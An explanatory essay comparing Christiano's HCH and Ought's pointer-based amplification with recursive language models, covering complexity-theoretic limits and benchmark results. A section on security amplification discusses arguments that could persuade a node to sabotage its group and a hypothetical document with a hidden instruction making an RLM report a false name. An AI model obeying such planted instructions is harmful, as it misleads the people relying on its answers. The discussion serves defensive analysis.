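More time rarely makes a person's answer worse, because she can stop when she is finished. A large context window is just as harmless if it stays mostly empty. The harm comes from filling it, because everything in the window can affect each token the model writes, and the model can't put a page aside as a person can.

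Extra context for a model is therefore like extra paper on a person's desk. A person with 15 minutes and a 200-page file may well do worse than someone with only the right page. With more time, she can sort through the file and catch up. A longer list takes her longer to count, but the tally marks she has already made don't make the next line harder to read. A model's notes share a window with the list, and both can interfere with how it processes the next line.

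In HCH, then, the only reasons to give each person less time are cost and Ought's aim of getting people to write their reasoning down. In an RLM, it can make sense to give a sub-call much less text than its window holds, even if tokens are free. The 10 million tokens about the bridge and the dam fit into 100 sub-calls of 100,000 tokens each, which may work well if each sub-call only has to find the names of a few engineers. If each had to count something on every page, GPT-5-mini's OOLONG scores suggest slices closer to 8,000 tokens, where it scores 85 instead of 41. That would take 1,250 sub-calls. If each returned 1,000 tokens, the replies would total 1.25 million tokens, far too many for one call to read, so the tree would need another level, shorter replies or code to combine them.

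Splitting a long input into smaller slices doesn't guarantee a more accurate final answer. Suppose we replace one call on 128,000 tokens with 16 calls on 8,000 tokens each, and treat the scores at those lengths as the chance of a correct answer. If the final answer is right only when all 16 parts are right, the chance is 0.85¹⁶, or about 7%, compared with 41% for the single call. Splitting should help with a question about the most common type, because the final answer can be right even if several parts are slightly off.

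Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that the lists in OOLONG allow a more extreme split, in which a model labels one entry at a time and a program adds up the labels. A list of 128,000 tokens would take about 3,200 calls, but each call would read only one entry, a question of a line or two, and no model would have to count.

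## Working on an input that no node sees whole

Some node has to direct the splitting of the OOLONG list into 3,200 single entries without reading the list. HCH and RLMs both make this possible by giving the data a name. The node refers to the text by that name, and the text stays elsewhere until a node needs to read part of it.

### Pointers

In the simplest version of Ought's scheme, a worker has to write out everything a helper needs to know. Workers then can't even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could get the list to the first worker. Ought addresses this with pointers, which are short names for data that a worker can pass on without reading it. A worker puts square brackets around the parts of a question she wants to hide, so "What is [300] × [5,019]?" might reach the helper as "What is #1 × #2?". The helper can expand #1 to see the number, or use #1 in a further question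 without expanding it.

To sort a list, the first worker could receive "Sort #1", expand the pointer one step and see "the list made of #2 followed by #3". She asks one helper to sort #2 and another to sort #3. They reply with two sorted lists, #4 and #5, and she asks a third helper to merge them. This helper looks only at the first item of each list. If the smaller item is a 3 at the start of #4, the helper asks someone else to merge the rest of #4 with #5, gets back the pointer #6, and replies "the list that starts with 3 and continues with #6". Nobody sees more than two items. Sorting a million items this way takes up to 19 million comparisons and over 20 million workers, most of whom need only a few seconds.

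A worker can read a book the same way, starting with the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Ought points out that a page with arrows to the previous and next pages serves the same purpose, though most readers wouldn't think of the arrows as pointers.

The data behind a pointer never changes, so each worker only has to give the reply that is most helpful to the person who asked. If workers could alter a list that others were using, a sensible change in one part of the tree could spoil work in another.

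Pointers also let a system reuse instructions. The first worker in the sorting example never looked at an item, so she would do the same with any list that comes in two parts. A system that saves her instructions can handle the next such list without asking anyone. With enough saved instructions, it would have something close to an ordinary sorting program.

Although pointers let such a tree carry out any computation in principle, each worker still needs a workspace. For this, Ought considered plain text, outlines, labelled slots that a worker can overwrite, and a notebook like Jupyter, which mixes text with code and its results. A worker would see only a fixed-size part of any of these. Overwriting keeps the workspace small, but when a different person takes each step, the next person sees only the latest version and not how it came about.

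### Helpers who stay available

In HCH as described so far, each helper answers only one question. Christiano also proposed "strong HCH", in which Hugh can ask the same helper follow-up questions and mention that helper in messages to others.

Ought treats these helpers as another kind of pointer. The pointer @1 stands for a new helper. When a worker sends @1 a message, she gets a reply and a second pointer, @2, which stands for the helper who remembers the exchange. @1 still stands for the helper as he was before the exchange, so she can also send @1 a different opening question and compare the replies.

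Strong HCH would help when a leaf reads a page saying that a bridge's engineer arrived "from the works upriver" but reports only his name. The worker above could go back and ask that leaf where the engineer had worked before. In ordinary HCH, a new person would have to read the page from the beginning.

Strong HCH weakens the time limit, because a helper who remembers a thousand follow-up questions has thought for much longer than 15 minutes. Ought avoids this by giving each follow-up to a different person, who reads the record so far. It uses the same solution when a worker has to wait for an answer.

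The root of a default RLM can't return to an earlier sub-call either, so any follow-up has to include the same slice of text again.

### Hiding the question as well

With pointers alone, a worker still reads her question and decides by herself what to do next. Christiano's meta-execution splits up this decision too.

Suppose the task is to read a book and explain why a character did something. In Ought's account, the worker sees a question about what to do in the situation described by #1, not the task itself. If she expands #1, she learns only that it is a question whose first word is #2 and whose remaining words are #3. If she expands #2, she gets one pointer to the word's first letter and another to the rest.

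A message consists of text with pointers to other messages or to helpers. A worker can follow a pointer, create a new helper, send a helper a message and see the reply, or finish with a reply of her own. Since her reply may consist mostly of pointers, the system has to decode it by asking simpler questions, such as what its first character is.

We can write M[H] for any scheme M that relies on a worker H. Meta-execution replaces each call to H with a run of the whole scheme, which gives M[M[H]]. If each of the 4,466 people in the tree for the bridge and the dam needed a tree of the same size to decide what to do, the job would take about 20 million people. Christiano was willing to add a lot of work to protect workers from what they read.

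### The loop of an RLM

Zhang and colleagues define the RLM with a short procedure, which they call Algorithm 1:

1. The system opens a Python session that contains the prompt as a variable and a function that launches sub-calls.
2. It starts a history for the root model that contains only the short description of the prompt.
3. The root reads the history and writes code.
4. The session runs the code, including any sub-calls it launches, and keeps the new variables.
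5. The system adds the code to the history, together with the length and the first few lines of anything the code printed.
6. If the code has set a variable called Final, the system returns its contents as the answer. If not, it goes back to step 3.

Truncating the printed output in step 5 is essential because the root could otherwise print the whole prompt and fill its window in one turn. Truncation forces the root to search the text or send parts of it to sub-calls. Ought's limit on the visible part of a workspace has much the same effect.

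The algorithm doesn't specify how the root should divide the text, but in their instructions to GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues strongly encouraged sub-calls. They told it that each sub-call can handle around 500,000 characters, so the root might send ten documents at a time. That's about 125,000 tokens at four characters per token, a size that suits searching better than counting.

Qwen3-Coder, a large open model also tested as a root, needed a warning about the cost of sub-calls. Without it, the model made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks.

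### A similar system that works much less well

For contrast, Zhang and colleagues describe Algorithm 2, in which a model can also run code, search and make sub-calls. They find three flaws in it:

- The prompt goes straight into the model's history. If it is too long for the window, the system has to fall back on compaction.
- The model writes the final answer itself, so the answer can't be longer than its window.
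- Running code and making a sub-call are separate actions. Code can't launch sub-calls, so the model has to write out each one.

Ought's workers avoid the first two problems because they can receive and return long lists as pointers. They still have to write out every sub-question, but this matters less for them because their helpers can delegate too. If each worker splits their list in two, 20 levels are enough to reach a million separate items, and nobody has to write more than a few short messages.

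In Algorithm 2, a sub-call has no helpers of its own, so one model has to write out all the sub-questions.

### One question from start to finish

One test question describes a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, and a town that holds a yearly festival named after the stew. It asks who won the beauty pageant at the thirteenth festival. The answer is somewhere in 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues show how an RLM with GPT-5 as its root found it.

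GPT-5 seems to have guessed from its training that the stew was dinengdeng, a Filipino dish. In its first turn, it wrote code that searched all the documents for nine terms, including "dinengdeng", "Agoo" (a town in the Philippines), "beauty pageant" and "Miss". The search took 0.16 seconds. The code printed up to five matches for each term, with 400 characters on either side. The output was at most about 9,000 tokens, or 0.1% of the documents.

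One match came from an article about the festival in Agoo. In its second turn, the root sent this text to a sub-call, which replied that the winner was probably Maria Dalmacio. The code stored the reply in a variable and printed it.

In its third turn, the root checked the result with two more sub-calls. One confirmed from the article that the festival was in its thirteenth year in 2017 and identified Maria Camille Dalmacio as the winner of Miss Agoo 2017. The other removed her middle name, because the answer needed only her first and last names. The root then returned the correct answer. The whole run cost about eight cents.

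No node read most of the documents, and the run depended heavily on GPT-5's good guess at the stew's name. The search stopped after five matches per term and ignored capitalization, so "Miss" would also match "mission" and "permission". Without that guess, five matches for "festival" and five for "Miss" could easily have left out the article. GPT-5 could still have tried other terms or sent every document to a sub-call, at a higher cost.

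Another run shows what can go wrong when the answer is in a variable. Qwen3-Coder had to list every pair of users in an OOLONG-Pairs input who met a condition. Sub-calls labelled the 787 entries in batches of 100, code selected the 131 users who qualified, and a loop stored all 8,515 pairs in a variable. If the labels were right, the variable held the correct answer.

Qwen3-Coder tried to return the variable but failed. It then checked samples of the answer, repeated the labelling several times, and finally wrote out its own answer, which was wrong. When Zhang and colleagues collected Qwen3-Coder's runs to train a smaller model, they found that 13% of turns misused the command for returning a variable, and 16% misused the one for returning a written answer. They suggest that training models to work as RLMs would help.

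### Variables compared with pointers

A variable in an RLM does much the same job as one of Ought's pointers, but there are some important differences:

| | Ought's pointers | Variables in a default RLM |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the name | Any worker who receives it | The root, through its code |
| What a helper receives | A question that can contain pointers | A question with the text pasted in |
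| Whether the data can change | No | Yes |
| Who sorts and counts | Workers | Code |

The root can refer to text by a variable name in its code, but a sub-call receives the text itself, which must fit in its window. In the deeper trees that Zhang and colleagues tested, a sub-call can be a full RLM with its own Python session. The code then copies a slice of the prompt into a variable in that session, so the sub-call can work on text it can't read in full. It still can't access the rest of the prompt. By contrast, one of Ought's workers could follow a pointer to the next page if the data included one.

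Only the root's code can change the root's variables, so helpers are unlikely to interfere with each other. But the root can overwrite a good result with a bad one, which can't happen with Ought's pointers.

The biggest practical difference is that recursive language models can run code. Sorting a million numbers takes one line of Python and about a second at most, whereas it would take over 20 million of Ought's workers. But code can only use what it can calculate from the characters. Before it can sort a million complaints by how serious they are, some node has to read each one.

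The humans in HCH can have computers. Workers had them in HCH's forerunner and would have them in Ought's notebook. With a computer, Hugh could search the documents about the bridge and the dam as quickly as an RLM.

### A system that met both limits

*Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper that Christiano co-wrote before RLMs existed, describes a way to summarize whole novels with a version of GPT-3. The novels were too long for both the model, which could take in only 2,048 tokens, and the people training it, who would have needed many hours to read a whole novel and judge one summary.

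A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained it by writing and comparing summaries at various levels. At the higher levels, they could judge the work fairly quickly by reading the model's summaries of the parts instead of the book.

The results were sensible, and for about 5% of the books they matched human-written summaries. But many read like a list of events. The model also made mistakes when a passage didn't make sense by itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues pointed out that a detail near the start of a mystery may only turn out to matter near the end, after the summaries have dropped it.

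The system had no pointers, so a node couldn't reread an earlier page to clear up a question about the dance, or check the clue after reading the solution of the mystery. The root of an RLM can do both, because the whole book stays in a variable. But it can still lose information as the older system did. One of the worked examples in its instructions has it go through a book section by section, carrying forward notes on what it has found, and anything missing from the notes is lost unless the root goes back for it.

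### Small nodes as protection

The people who trained OpenAI's system read summaries to save time. In meta-execution, Christiano had another reason to keep a worker from seeing a whole text, since reading it might corrupt her judgment.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano imagines a clever argument that persuades one member of a group of copies of himself to sabotage the group. Asking ten copies instead of one wouldn't help, because the same argument would persuade all ten. He calls such an argument an attack, and the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than its members "security amplification".

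He hopes that an attack has to be fairly complex. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k⁰ the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split further. If k⁰ is less than kᴬ, the group could split every question until no piece is complex enough to contain an attack.

To measure complexity, Christiano imagines that he picks questions at random, using any method that isn't deliberately harmful. If µ(Q) is the probability that he picks Q, its complexity is

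k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Half the time, he picks a random question and then takes one of its sub-questions. A question is therefore complex if it would rarely come up.

Sub-questions tend to be simpler than the questions they come from, and pointers help by hiding details that would identify the parent. For example, "When did [a] happen?" can come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" or many other questions. If each question has N sub-questions, the probability of picking this one is at least the total probability of all its parent questions divided by 2N. It is therefore more probable, and in that sense simpler, than any parent that accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total. For N = 16, this condition means that someone who saw only the sub-question would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing that parent.

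Christiano also considers how people could test whether simple questions are safe. One person trying a new question every 30 seconds as a full-time job would get through about 200,000 in a year, and ten people 2 million. He thinks that by concentrating on likely weaknesses, they could test the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, but not 10³⁰.

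This is a sketch rather than a proof, and Christiano says that his definition of complexity can't be the right one. The group might do harm even if no worker reads an attack. One worker could describe what the user wants, and another could look for the action that best fits the description. Both steps seem harmless, but together they could make the group pursue a slightly wrong goal very effectively. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution can't provide security by itself, although he still found the general approach plausible.

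A model's context window is limited for other reasons, mainly hardware and training. Developers want it to be larger, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to keep growing. Still, an RLM's structure may protect it somewhat. Suppose one of the documents about the bridge contains a hidden instruction to report a false name. In the default RLM, the sub-call that reads it can't run code or contact other nodes, so it can only return a bad reply. If the root asked for one of six labels, its code can reject any other reply.

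But this protection has large gaps. The root controls the code, and it also reads raw text, as it did in the search for the stew. A sub-call with 500,000 characters of text can contain a very complex attack, and the code can't distinguish a false name from a true one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test RLMs on hostile documents, and they describe the best ways to build guardrails as largely unexplored.

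### What small nodes can't do

Some abilities are lost when a task is split into parts. Someone who has learned French by hearing and reading it can translate a sentence but may not be able to explain how. If each helper sees only one word, none of them can tell whether "avocat" means a lawyer or an avocado. *universality and security amplification* credits the translation example to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals.

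Christiano accepts that the group would translate badly. After enough rounds of splitting, it might know no French and could only suggest looking in a dictionary. He still proposes splitting tasks, which replaces Hugh with what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion most common questions.

The important question then is whether enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily intelligent as a group, despite lacking much of what Hugh knows. If so, they could get the missing knowledge from outside, for example by learning to use dictionaries or human translators, but they would have to weigh the benefit against the risk that those sources contain attacks. Christiano doesn't claim to know whether such a group would be capable enough.

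His reply works better for French than for HCH's original purpose, because a group can look up French words but not Hugh's considered judgment. If Hugh's sense that a plan is unfair depends on seeing the whole plan at once, a group in which no one sees the whole plan might reach a different verdict.

An RLM can avoid much of this problem because it has no security reason to keep the pieces small. If a sentence, contract or short novel makes sense only as a whole, the root can send all of it to one sub-call. This causes some context rot, and it doesn't work for a text longer than the sub-call's window.

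## What limited nodes can compute together in theory

Christiano left open whether a large enough group of very limited overseers could become arbitrarily intelligent. The question becomes simpler if we replace Hugh with an algorithm that never makes a mistake. We can then use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out which problems a tree of such algorithms can solve.

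The theory sorts yes/no problems by how fast the cost of solving them grows with the length n of the input. A cost is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Four classes matter here:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as whether a list contains a duplicate.
- **PSPACE** contains those that need only polynomial memory, however many steps they take. An example is whether a Sokoban puzzle, in which a player pushes crates around a warehouse, has a solution.
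- **EXP** contains those that an algorithm can solve in 2 to the power of a polynomial number of steps, such as who can force a win from a position in Go on an n × n board.
- **R** contains every decidable problem, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, at whatever cost.

Each class includes the ones before it. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with polynomial memory, like a model that relies on compaction, can run for at most exponentially many steps before it loops. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P and that R is larger than EXP. Most also expect PSPACE to lie strictly between P and EXP, but nobody has proved it.

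### People with polynomial time

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applies these classes to HCH. He assumes that a person can solve any problem in P and nothing harder. The person can consult a model for free, and training has worked perfectly, so the model answers every question exactly as a person with access to the model would. This makes the model a fixed point, like the one in HCH's forerunner. HCH "accesses" a class if people have a strategy that makes the model right about every problem in the class, even if they can't check its answers.

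His proofs use a Turing machine, a very simple computer that can run any algorithm. It has a long tape of cells with one symbol in each, and a head that sits on one cell. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's internal state determine which symbol the machine writes there, which state it enters and whether the head moves left or right.

Hubinger first showed that HCH accesses PSPACE. A person receives a full description of the machine, including everything on its tape. She carries out one step and sends the new description to a copy, who does the next. When the machine halts, the answer travels back up the chain. Since everyone has to copy the tape, it can only be polynomially long. (As written, the machine starts on a blank tape, so the input never reaches it, but this is easy to repair. Hubinger says that he isn't a complexity theorist and that his proofs are probably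 uglier than necessary.)

In a July 2020 follow-up, he raised the result to EXP with a strategy in which nobody copies the tape. Both results are lower bounds, so HCH may be able to do more.

### A million steps, one cell at a time

Suppose a machine runs for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps and finishes with its answer in cell 0. The root asks one question: "What is in cell 0 at step 1,048,576?"

Each node in the tree gets a question of the form "What is in cell i at step t?" The answer is the symbol in that cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state. The head moves at most one cell per step, so the answer depends only on cells i − 1, i and i + 1 at step t − 1, and the node asks about those three. The symbol in cell i can change only if the head was there, in which case the machine's rules give the new symbol. If the head was in a neighbouring cell, the rules determine whether it moved to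 cell i. The questions end at step 0, when the tape holds the input.

Hubinger's strategy counts cells from the head's position, but it works for the same reason. Although the tape may be exponentially long, a node only has to name a cell and a step. For 2²⁰ steps, that takes about 41 binary digits, 20 for the step and 21 for the cell, because the head could have moved in either direction. Even 2²⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could ever run, would need only about 400 binary digits, or 120 decimal digits, which a person could copy out well within 15 minutes.

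The tree has more than a million levels, because each question leads to questions about the step before. The number of calls triples with every level, reaching 3.5 billion after 20 levels, and the total for the whole run has about 500,000 digits. Nearly all of these calls are repeats, because neighbouring cells depend on many of the same earlier cells. If the system stores and reuses each answer, it needs only about 1.1 trillion calls, one for each distinct question. That is still a million times the number of steps the machine takes by itself.

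Ought also considered storing answers for reuse. It treated this as a way to save work and set it aside because it wanted to know what amplification could achieve in principle, regardless of how many calls it took.

### Models with a limited context

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li ask the same question about models that can only call a copy of themselves and return an answer. They distinguish local space, the length of the longest single context, from global space, the total length of all the contexts open at once, including those waiting for a reply. Only the active context has to fit in the model's window, since the system can keep the others in ordinary storage. The paper therefore limits local space to S tokens, where S is at least the length of the input, and leaves global space unlimited.

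Without sub-calls, a node with a context of length S can produce at most S tokens of reasoning, and producing each one means looking back over up to S earlier tokens. The node can therefore solve every problem that takes about S steps, but none that takes much more than S². For GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, S² is about 74 billion, and a laptop can do that many simple operations in about a minute. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem ignores constant factors.

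**With a fixed number of levels**, the model can solve any problem that needs about S cells of memory, however long it takes. One level of sub-calls is enough. The sub-call simulates a Turing machine, writing one token for each step. When its context is nearly full, it condenses its output into a description of the current tape and returns this to the root as the beginning of a new sub-call. The root only has to finish launching that call, and the simulation continues in a fresh context.

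This amounts to compaction done with sub-calls, and ordinary compaction solves the same problems. Yang, Srebro and Li prove that no method that keeps all the work in a single context can do better.

In theory, a simple sliding window can solve the same problems as compaction. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) studies a model that sees only the last s tokens, so each new token pushes out the oldest. The paper proves that this model can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s cells of memory, provided that s is at least the length of the input. The model keeps the machine's tape in its window and repeatedly copies it from the oldest end to the newest, changing the symbol under the head along the way. One step of the machine can take about s tokens, so with a window of 272,000 tokens, this method could use hundreds of thousands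 of times as many tokens as compaction.

**With any number of levels**, a recursive model can solve every problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps, where O(S) means at most a constant times S. The proof splits up the machine's run much as in the example above, except that separate calls find the machine's state, the position of the head and the contents of a cell. This makes the number of calls grow like 4^t unless the system stores answers. Each context holds the input and a few numbers whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

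A second proof resembles Christiano's chess example. Each node holds one position in a kind of game, asks who wins from each of the two positions that can follow, and combines the answers. Every position fits in S tokens, but a line of play can be exponentially long.

Yang, Srebro and Li also show that more elaborate systems can't compute more than this. They consider any system in which fixed programs can call models, tools and further runs of themselves, with each run storing at most L symbols. Only 2^O(L) questions fit within that limit, so an ordinary computer could list them all in a table. It would fill in the answers that need no further runs, then repeatedly add those that depend only on answers already in the table, finishing within 2^O(L) steps. If the number of levels of recursion is fixed, the computer can instead follow one branch at a time, using only about L cells of memory.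 Both limits assume that the tools aren't too powerful.

The paper counts depth inconsistently. In its theorems, depth is the number of contexts open at once, including the root's, so a depth of 1 means no sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues would call that a recursion depth of 0. But its introduction uses "depth 1" for one level of sub-calls.

### Limits on time and limits on context

Hubinger limits each node's time, while Yang, Srebro and Li limit its context, but both arrive at EXP when the limits are polynomial. The table of answers suggests that EXP is also the upper limit for ordinary HCH, as long as all questions stay within a fixed polynomial length and every chain of questions ends.

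In shallow trees, however, the time and context limits aren't equivalent. Someone with polynomial time can ask only polynomially many questions. In a tree with three levels, the total work is a product of a few polynomials, which is still a polynomial, so the whole group can solve only problems in P. A context limit doesn't cap the number of questions this way, because the root in the compaction scheme can launch sub-calls forever without any of them leaving anything in the root's context.

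| Shape of the tree | Each person has polynomial time | Each model has a polynomial context |
|---|---|---|
| One node | P | P |
| A fixed number of levels | P | PSPACE |
| Any number of levels | EXP | EXP |

So in a shallow tree, such as the default RLM's, a limited context window restricts computation less than limited thinking time does. In a deep tree the difference disappears, because a long enough chain of people can keep computing, as the root of the compaction scheme does.

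### Storage outside the nodes

Pointers raise the limit much further. Ought claims that a mechanism with pointers is computationally universal, meaning it can run any program, whether the workers form a tree or a chain. Each worker carries out one step of a Turing machine. She sees the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the tape on the left and right. She writes the new symbol, follows one pointer by one cell and hands over to the next worker. Nobody copies the tape, so it can be as long as necessary. Hubinger uses the same idea to prove that HCH with pointers accesses R.

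Ought's claim is correct, and it means that outside storage extends what limited nodes can compute more than delegation does. A chain of people who leave each other notes of polynomial length can solve the problems in PSPACE. With pointers, the chain can solve the problems in R, while a tree without pointers can solve those in EXP. The chain also needs only about a million workers for a computation of a million steps, compared with a trillion calls in a tree that stores its answers.

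But universality only means that the group can run a program if someone gives it one. A cheap chip could replace the workers in the chain, who only look up rules in a table. Nobody has such a table for explaining why a character in a book did something.

Yang, Srebro and Li correctly describe their result as proof that any computable problem can be split up recursively, but the pieces are the steps of a program that already solves the problem. Someone stuck on a problem in the middle of a mathematics textbook doesn't have that program. Li and Wang note that a model could instead run Levin's universal search, which tries all possible programs in parallel and, for problems whose solutions are easy to check, is as fast as the best of them up to a constant factor. But that factor roughly doubles with each binary digit of the program, so finding a program of just 100 digits could take about 10³⁰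 times as long as running it.

### Does an RLM's storage count?

Yang, Srebro and Li class Zhang and colleagues' RLM as a method with shallow recursion, and say such methods are no more powerful than compaction. Whether this is right depends on how we count the Python session.

Their limit L covers everything that a controlling program stores during a run, including text that no model reads. If the Python session is part of that program, L includes the whole prompt and every variable. For the documents about the bridge and the dam, L is then at least 10 million tokens. The theorem then implies only that the RLM is no more powerful than compaction in a window of that size, which is of little use to someone whose model has a window of 272,000 tokens.

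In their definition, a tool is a fixed function that always returns the same reply to the same query. The session doesn't fit this definition because it stores variables from one turn to the next. Their comparison with compaction therefore applies to the sub-calls in an RLM but not to the system as a whole.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, call the part of a system that decides what goes into the window its context manager. They note that if the context manager can run Python, the system is universal whatever model it contains. This applies to an RLM with unlimited storage, so we can't learn anything about the model from what the RLM can compute in principle. In practice, an RLM's performance depends on whether the root writes useful code and whether the sub-calls get right what code can't do, such as deciding how serious a complaint is.

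### From ideal nodes to real ones

The theorems for recursive models require every context to be at least as long as the input, so taken literally, they don't cover GPT-5 working on 10 million tokens of documents. Yang, Srebro and Li stress that recursion doesn't shorten what a node has to read, and that it doesn't help a model find a small detail in a long text unless the model has another way to locate the right part.

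In the example with the million steps, the input matters only at step 0, when a node has to report what was in some cell at the start. If the node can look up that one symbol, no node needs the rest of the input, and questions of a few dozen binary digits are enough. A variable in an RLM or a pointer in Ought's scheme allows this lookup. Small nodes can therefore use storage to work on a long input and recursion to carry out long reasoning about it.

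The theorems also let the limit on each node grow with the input. Cui and colleagues object that this describes a family of models, with larger models for longer inputs, whereas a real model has a fixed window size. They show that with a fixed window, compaction provides only a constant amount of memory, however long the input is. The same model has memory proportional to the input's length if the system instead keeps the text outside the window, feeds the model the beginning of it, removes one token at a time from the front and adds each new token at the end.

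People have fixed limits too, and a 15-minute limit doesn't grow with the question. A commenter on Hubinger's post wrote that "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits". He pointed out that he could solve any logic puzzle of a certain kind with fewer than ten clauses, although nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such puzzles in general. But he couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P.

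For long reasoning, though, the number of calls probably matters more than the size of the node. A computation of 2²⁰⁰ steps would take an impossible number of calls, even though the 400 digits needed for it would fit in GPT-5's window hundreds of times over.

Another comment on the post uses this to object to HCH itself. No one can build a machine that solves problems outside P (at least for large inputs), but perfectly trained HCH would solve them, so no one can build perfectly trained HCH. Safety arguments that assume perfect training then wouldn't apply to the systems people build. The reply was that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm works under ideal conditions gives us some more confidence in it. That seems a reasonable way to read Hubinger's results, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a safety argument for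 a real system has to cover imperfect training.

Every node in these proofs is also perfectly reliable. If workers make one mistake per 10,000 steps on average and nobody corrects it, the chance that a chain of 2²⁰ steps is free of mistakes is practically zero. With one mistake per million steps, it is about 35%. Ought wrote that a scheme has to amplify reliability along with capability. Yang, Srebro and Li argue that a single long context would suffer from mistakes too, and that a sub-call discards its working, which keeps mistakes in that working out of other contexts. But a wrong answer is still returned to the node that made the call, and if the system stores answers to save work, it reaches every node that asks the same question.

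The proofs show that a suitable model exists, but not that training will find it. Yang, Srebro and Li did also train small models on logic puzzles and a small version of Go. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, by the same group, takes up learning. It proves that a slightly larger model can do everything the recursive model does if its window holds the complete record of the recursive run. On problems like those in training, sub-calls therefore bring little benefit beyond saving space.

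The advantage of seeing only the current sub-problem appears on unfamiliar problems. In add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts, doubling gives 4, squaring gives 6 and adding 1 gives 7. A model that sees the complete record also sees these intermediate values. If one of them happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, the model may learn to copy it, because copying is a simpler rule than doing the arithmetic. Such a model can provably be right on every record like those in training and still fail when given one of the sub-problems by itself. A model that sees only the current sub-problem can't learn to copy a number from outside it.

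## Experiments with inputs too long for one model call

"No single model could have answered this" can mean that the input doesn't fit in the model's window, that it fits but the model answers incorrectly, or that the model fails even when it can compact its context and run code on the text. Only the last kind of failure would show that a question needs sub-calls, because the model would already have the other advantages of a recursive language model.

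Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with and without these aids. BrowseComp-Plus is their test with a thousand documents per question, and the other two tests use OOLONG's lists. The scores are out of 100:

| | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Number of questions | 150 | 50 | 20 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
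| With compaction | 71 | 46 | 0.1 |
| With code but no sub-calls | 88 | 36 | 44 |
| RLM with one level of sub-calls | 91 | 56 | 58 |

For compaction, a small model called GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries and GPT-5 gave the final answer.

### Inputs that don't fit

GPT-5 alone scored 0 on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents are too long for one call. When it could run code but not make sub-calls, it answered 132 of the 150 questions correctly, compared with 137 for the RLM. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, answered 141 correctly when the documents were in a file it could search. Gaps of four or five questions could easily be due to chance.

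So one node can find an answer in 10 million tokens if the text stays outside its window and it has a way to search. Results from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, also support this. It scored 0 on BrowseComp-Plus with the documents in its prompt and 84 with them in a file. On CodeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about software projects of up to 4.2 million tokens, putting the text in a file raised its score from 12 to 62. Claude Code can also delegate, but it has to write out each request. These results agree with the theory, in which storage outside the nodes extends what they can do more than delegation does.

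Zhang and colleagues also took 20 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions and varied the number of documents. GPT-5 alone got worse as the number grew, even when a search engine had picked out documents for it. With all thousand documents, the RLM answered all 20 questions correctly, and the version without sub-calls answered 18 correctly.

On the full set, sub-calls raised the average cost per question from $0.44 to $0.99. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini would cost between $1.50 and $2.75 to read all the documents once, so the typical run must have left most of them unread.

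### Inputs that fit

The OOLONG list takes up less than half of GPT-5's context window, but GPT-5 alone scores 44 on it, 12 points below the RLM. With 50 questions, some of that lead could be luck.

If each question is marked right or wrong, a score of p on N questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For scores of 44% and 56% with N = 50, that is 7 points each, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 10 points. The RLM's lead over GPT-5 alone is little more than one standard error. Its 20-point lead over code without sub-calls is about two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence but not conclusive.

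These estimates are rough. OOLONG gives partial credit for numerical answers, and a question-by-question comparison would probably be more precise because both systems answered the same questions. In a separate test of many input lengths, the RLM also beat GPT-5 at every one above about 16,000 tokens, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, and many of them differ only in the labels they ask about. The score was 44 without sub-calls and 58 with them, but the standard error of that difference could be as large as 16 points, so the gain may be noise. The increase from 0.1 to 44 is too large to be noise, but it came from code alone, which meant GPT-5 didn't have to write out thousands of pairs.

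### What sub-calls add to code

Here is the effect of sub-calls on GPT-5 for all four tasks, starting with the smallest gain:

| Task | What each answer depends on | Code only | With sub-calls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | A few documents | 88 | 91 | 3 |
| CodeQA | A few files | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Nearly every pair of lines | 44 | 58 | 14 |
| OOLONG | Nearly every line | 36 | 56 | 20 |

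Sub-calls help most when every line needs a judgment that code can't make. A model that could run code but not make sub-calls resorted to keywords to sort OOLONG's questions by type. But "What is a tonne?" and "What king is satirized in the line..." both start with "What", although the first calls for a definition and the second for a person. This probably explains why the model did worse on OOLONG with code and no sub-calls than GPT-5 did by reading the list directly.

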